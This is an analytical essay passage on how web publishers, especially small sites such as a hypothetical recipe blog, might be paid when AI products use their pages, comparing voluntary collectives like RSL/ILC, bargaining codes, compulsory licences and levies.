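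A bar that plays songs without a licence is also plainly breaking the law. Courts haven't settled whether an AI company needs permission to retrieve a page, so a collective of web publishers can't yet rely on the legal threat that makes bars pay.

Even with these advantages, the music business took longer to recover than most bloggers could wait. By Woahn's timeline, its income passed its old peak in about 2019, twenty years after the file-sharing service Napster began to destroy CD sales.

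### Really Simple Licensing

RSL consists of a technical standard and a nonprofit collective. The standard lets a site state its terms in a file that programs can read. A site can use robots.txt only to ask crawlers to come in or stay out, but with an RSL file it can let search engines list a page and still charge for the page's use in AI summaries. According to *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, RSL Collective's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, terms can differ by type of use, type of user and country. The owner of the example recipe site could let universities read her pages for free and charge companies.

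RSL Standard lists payment terms that include free use, use in return for credit, payment per crawl and payment per inference, meaning each time a model uses the page to produce an answer. A site owner can have the RSL Collective handle all this by adding a few lines of code. In the collective's sample, the line `<permits type="usage">ai-all</permits>` allows every AI use, and another line points to the collective's standard licence for the payment terms.

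A crawler can ignore such a file as easily as it can ignore robots.txt. The network companies Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly have agreed to use the standard when they check crawlers, according to *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026).

Even a one-person site can join the collective. Membership is free, a publisher can join one month and leave the next, and members can still make their own deals or sell through a marketplace. Like ASCAP, the collective covers its costs by keeping a percentage of the licence fees. The Reuters Institute reports that members should be able to withdraw particular content at any time or refuse a particular buyer.

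Publishers have joined RSL quickly. Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* reported just over 50 partners in the months after the launch in September 2025. By November 2026, more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms had joined. Supporters include Reddit, *The Guardian*, the Associated Press and Serious Eats, a recipe site far better known than the example site.

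The collective took longer to find buyers. At a webinar that Veseling reported on in April 2026, its head of partnerships, John Boyden, said that compensation for the vast majority of publishers was "effectively zero". That November, the collective changed its name to the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and announced its first customer, Yahoo, whose AI search engine Scout will pay for content it uses in answers.

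Yahoo's licence shows that the system has a real buyer. But Yahoo helped to develop the standard and has supported the project since its launch, so its licence is weak evidence that a company with no stake in the project will pay. None of the largest AI companies was part of the announcement.

Yahoo pays the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) a blanket fee that rises with revenue. Leeds wouldn't tell Guaglione the amount. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Leeds as saying that the internet doesn't need "another black-box payment experiment" and promising clear rules for sharing the money. Those rules should make ILC easier to understand than Google's pilot, but members can't estimate their income without knowing the size of the fee.

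Under the rules, each publisher's share depends on how much of its content the AI product uses and whether the answer names the publisher. In Guaglione's example, a page that only helps to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results credited to the Associated Press. Google pays nothing for such a page, so ILC is more generous in that respect. But ILC's bonus for naming the publisher may favour well-known sites, as payment per citation can.

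### How large the fee would have to be

The recipe site needs $600 a month, or $7,200 a year, to replace the visits it lost. If ILC paid that much to each of 100,000 small sites, it would need $720 million a year for them. If large publishers received three-quarters of the money, as in the earlier revenue-share example, the total payout would be $2.88 billion. With 10% overheads added, AI companies would have to pay $3.2 billion.

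Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, has estimated that collective licences could bring publishers 15 to 35% of AI companies' revenue. To produce $3.2 billion in fees, the companies would need annual revenue of about $21 billion at the 15% rate, or about $9 billion at 35%. Guaglione reports that Mather based its estimate on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and a model of how AI systems improve with more training data.

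Mather's estimate of what licences could generate is encouraging for small publishers, but it depends on AI companies agreeing to pay such a share. No major AI company has accepted a rate close to it. ILC would also have to turn sites away to limit the money to 100,000 of them. If a million similar sites joined and the total fee stayed the same, each would get $60 a month.

### Licences for businesses

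Some collective licences already bring in money from companies whose staff use articles at work. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells a licence for ordinary office copying. Since 1 May 2025, the licence has also let staff include licensed articles in prompts to AI tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. The tools may not train on those articles, and the licence covers only publishers that take part.

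The CLA has also worked on a licence for AI developers, which it first planned to launch in the third quarter of 2025. It covers text used for training, fine-tuning (extra training for a narrower purpose) and retrieval. The licence is meant for publishers and authors who can't negotiate their own deals, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). Serena Dederding told a UK Parliament committee that existing deals tended to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers, and that the CLA hoped to launch its licence within the next year.

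CLA's *AI Solution* directs publishers to Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and authors to a separate society. They can join and still make direct deals. There are no public figures for payments under the licence. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* reports that PLS distributes more than £50 million a year from all its collective licensing, about half of it from corporate licences. Tom West, who runs PLS, says it is too early to estimate the income from AI.

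Factiva, a business news database owned by Dow Jones, is further along. About 5,000 of its 30,000 publishers have agreed to let clients use their articles in private AI systems. Each time one of these systems retrieves an article, Factiva records the use and owes the publisher a royalty. Factiva has direct access to these records, so its publishers depend less on the buyer's count than they would under Cloudflare's Pay Per Use. Factiva hasn't published the royalty amounts.

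In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center includes AI use in some of its corporate licences. It estimates use from samples and surveys and pays every six months. A sample can easily miss a small publisher, as with the one-in-1,000 sampling described earlier, though it will probably include a specialist journal that one industry reads every week.

These schemes suit publishers whose readers use their work in their jobs. A bank will pay for reliable reports on shipping but has little use for the recipe site's work. West also sees demand from developers of small AI models on subjects as narrow as horticulture.

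### Denmark's united front

Danish news publishers already bargain collectively, as RSL proposes for the web. Their collective, DPCMO, was founded in 2021 and represents almost the whole industry, including the public broadcaster. The Reuters Institute reports that DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines covering the short extracts in their results, but still disagrees with Google about the final price.

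The Danish collective has had no such success with OpenAI. Karen Rønde, who runs the collective, says OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them. No Danish news organisation has made a separate deal with OpenAI, so the company can't play one newspaper off against another. In February 2026 the collective announced that it was suing OpenAI.

Danish newspapers are close to the best case for voluntary bargaining because they have few substitutes. A collective can lower the cost of making a deal and stop publishers from undercutting each other, but it can't force an AI company to buy a licence.

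### Bargaining codes in Australia and Canada

A bargaining code is a law that makes large technology companies negotiate with news publishers. If talks fail, an arbitrator sets the price. Australia passed the first such law in 2021. In arbitration, each side would submit a final offer and the arbitrator would choose one, which discourages extreme demands.

Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week before the law passed, then returned after the government changed the bill. The government never formally applied the code to any company, but the threat of doing so led to more than 30 private deals. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator at the time, estimated that they were worth over A$200 million a year. News Corp and other large groups were among the main recipients, though the contracts are confidential. Some small newspapers got money by negotiating as a group through Country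 Press Australia, but Facebook refused to deal with the academic news site The Conversation. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it wouldn't renew its Australian deals.

Canada's Online News Act followed in 2023. That August, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid being covered by the law. Publishers received nothing from Meta under the act and lost the readers its services had sent them. Small local outlets had relied on Facebook more than national newspapers did, so they probably suffered most.

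Google agreed to pay the Canadian Journalism Collective C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. At most 30% can go to private broadcasters and 7% to the public broadcaster, which leaves at least C$63 million for newspapers and online news sites. The collective divides the money in proportion to the hours that journalists work. If the outlets sharing the C$63 million employed 4,000 full-time journalists in total, an outlet with two of them would get C$31,500 a year. That could pay part of a salary, and the outlet wouldn't need a lawyer to get it.

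A news site generally needs at least two journalists to qualify, so a reporter working alone gets nothing, however useful her work is. Australia's code required at least A$150,000 in annual revenue, and the recipe site would meet neither requirement.

AI companies could respond to a code that covers them by dropping news, as Meta did. A chatbot company's threat to do so would be weaker, because it sends Canadian publishers very few visits. Google could do more damage if it also removed ordinary search links, so a code would have to prevent it from punishing publishers that way.

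### A fee set by law

Under a compulsory licence, anyone may use a work without asking if they pay a fee set by law. The US already has several for music, including one for physical records and downloads under which unknown songwriters get the same rate as stars. Newsroom America reports that the US Copyright Royalty Judges set that rate at 13.6 cents per work for 2027.

According to Brookings, a study published by the European Parliament recommends such a system for AI, with a regulator setting the royalties. It argues that voluntary deals cover only some publishers, which leaves AI companies with incomplete and biased data. People also tend to produce less when these companies use their work without payment, so later models have worse material to learn from. A regulator could balance the interests of AI companies, creators and users while keeping enough money in the system to pay for new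 work.

A compulsory fee would fix two weaknesses in the voluntary schemes. All AI companies would have to pay, so none could leave the cost of supporting recipe blogs to its rivals. And a company couldn't save money by switching from one lentil soup recipe to another if both carried the same fee. It could still avoid the fee by using pages whose owners waived it or, unless the law also covered training, by answering from the model's memory.

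The regulator would still have to choose a price. The earlier estimates valued the clicks lost to an AI answer at roughly 0.06 to 0.69 cents, so even a fair regulator could be wrong by a factor of ten.

A collective licence also requires someone to find the owners of the work. The US Congress created the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) to run a blanket licence for streamed music. The MLC explains that streaming services pay its running costs, songwriters join for free, and it keeps a public database of who owns which song. Even so, Spotify, Apple and other services had to hand over $424.38 million in past royalties that nobody had matched to an owner, according to a headline listed in the MLC's *Music Ally* (2026). A web page at least has an address with an owner, but the person who runs the site must still register and claim the money.

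Dividing the money can take years. American cable companies pay into a shared fund under a compulsory licence when they carry broadcast programmes. Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations* reports that an appeals court threw out the division of the payments for 2014 to 2017 because of a fault in its final step. A media company can wait for a new decision more easily than a blogger with a hosting bill due this month.

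Still, such systems can handle a lot of money. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that the worldwide income of collecting societies rose by about 11% to a record, partly because of unusually high income at the MLC.

### Levies on AI companies

A levy charges a company without pricing each use. Many European countries add a small levy to devices that can copy music or text, and collecting societies share out the proceeds. The German society VG Wort already pays some bloggers this way. An author puts an invisible counter on her page, and the society pays for texts that are long enough and attract enough visits in a year. The visit requirement would be a poor fit for an AI levy, because a page would lose its payment just as AI answers took its readers.

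Australia has discussed two versions. The first, announced in December 2024, would charge large platforms whether or not they carried news, so removing news, as Meta did in Canada, wouldn't exempt them. Platforms could reduce the charge by making deals with publishers. The plan keeps the code's revenue threshold for publishers.

The second concerns AI. In September 2026 Australian media reported that ministers were considering legal protection for AI developers that paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals with copyright owners. On 19 October, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups published a letter to the prime minister opposing the idea. At that point, no rates or rules for dividing the fund had been published. If a set number of deals were enough to qualify for protection, a developer could sign with a few large publishers and owe small sites nothing.

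Licence fees might also fail to reach authors. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes research which found that licence fees under EU copyright law go to whoever owns the rights, who isn't necessarily the author. The research considers levies and a right to payment that authors would keep after selling their copyright. The recipe site's owner is both author and publisher, so she needs this protection less than a freelance journalist who has signed away their rights.

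### Who would qualify and who would gain

| | Voluntary collective, such as ILC | Bargaining code | Compulsory licence | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a publisher? | Anyone with content who joins | News businesses that pass the law's tests | Any copyright owner, unless the law is narrower | Whoever the law names |
| Who sets the price? | The collective and the buyer | The two sides, or an arbitrator | A regulator or judges | The legislature |
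| What decides each share? | Use in answers and credit | Private contracts, or journalists' hours in Canada | Reported uses | Samples, visits or a fixed formula |
| Could the recipe site qualify? | Yes | No | Probably | Only if the law covers more than news |
| Does it reward spam? | If AI answers use it | Very little | If AI answers use it | If the formula counts pages or visits |
| Could large companies take most of the money? | Yes, through heavier use and more credit | Yes, through private deals | Yes, through heavier use | Yes, unless the law reserves a part |

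The rules that best prevent spam also tend to exclude one-person sites. Canada's formula counts only journalists' hours, so publishing a thousand machine-written pages earns nothing extra. Payment per use lets a solo blogger qualify, but it also pays anyone whose machine-written pages get into AI answers. A collective could refuse such pages because American copyright protects only human work, though it would need a reliable way to recognise them. It could also pay sites nothing for their first months of membership, which would make setting up hundreds of new sites less profitable.

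A law could reserve money for small publishers. If 20% of a $100 million fund were split equally among 10,000 small sites, each would get $2,000 a year, or $167 a month. This is far more than the recipe site could expect from paid fetches at current prices, though well short of $600. Brookings proposes that any law explicitly include local and independent media.

### Consent, links and political influence

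In the letter to Australia's prime minister, the signatories object that a fund would let AI companies take work without permission unless the owner opted out. They object similarly to extended collective licensing, which lets an organisation that represents many owners also license the work of those who never joined. They expect this to lower the price of voluntary deals and destroy a growing market.

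Compulsory licensing could hurt large publishers, which can sell exclusive access only if they can refuse everyone else. It would hurt a recipe blogger less, because AI companies already use many pages without asking and she has no deal to lose. In the Brookings commentary, Radsch prefers a version that would let publishers opt out and negotiate for themselves. An owner who cares more about control than money would still have to learn that the scheme existed and apply to leave it.

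Critics of the Australian and Canadian codes, including the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, have objected to making companies pay for links. A company that has to pay for links has a reason to remove them, as happened with news on Facebook in Canada. A law on AI answers could avoid this problem by charging for the text of the answer and leaving links free.

A charge on reading would be harder to limit fairly, because researchers and archives use the same kind of crawler as AI companies. RSL lets sites make exceptions for noncommercial and educational users. *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (Creative Commons, 2025) describes the organisation's involvement in RSL as a way to bring more choice into such systems. A legal exception would protect researchers better than one that depends on each site's settings.

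A collective can also become a powerful middleman. BMI ran on a not-for-profit basis for most of its history, but it switched to a for-profit model in 2022 and a private equity firm bought it in 2024. ILC's members can leave at short notice, which gives its managers a reason to keep costs low, but that protection would weaken if one collective became the only way to get paid. A fixed fee could keep out start-ups and so entrench the largest AI companies, but Leeds argues that ILC avoids this by charging a share of revenue.

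Newspapers worry most that publishers may hesitate to criticise a government that decides who counts as a journalist or how much publishers receive. A formula such as Canada's leaves less room for favouritism than a grant committee would, and an independent body can handle the payments. But the legislature can still change the formula, so a newspaper that gets a fifth of its income this way has a strong financial interest in who wins the next election.
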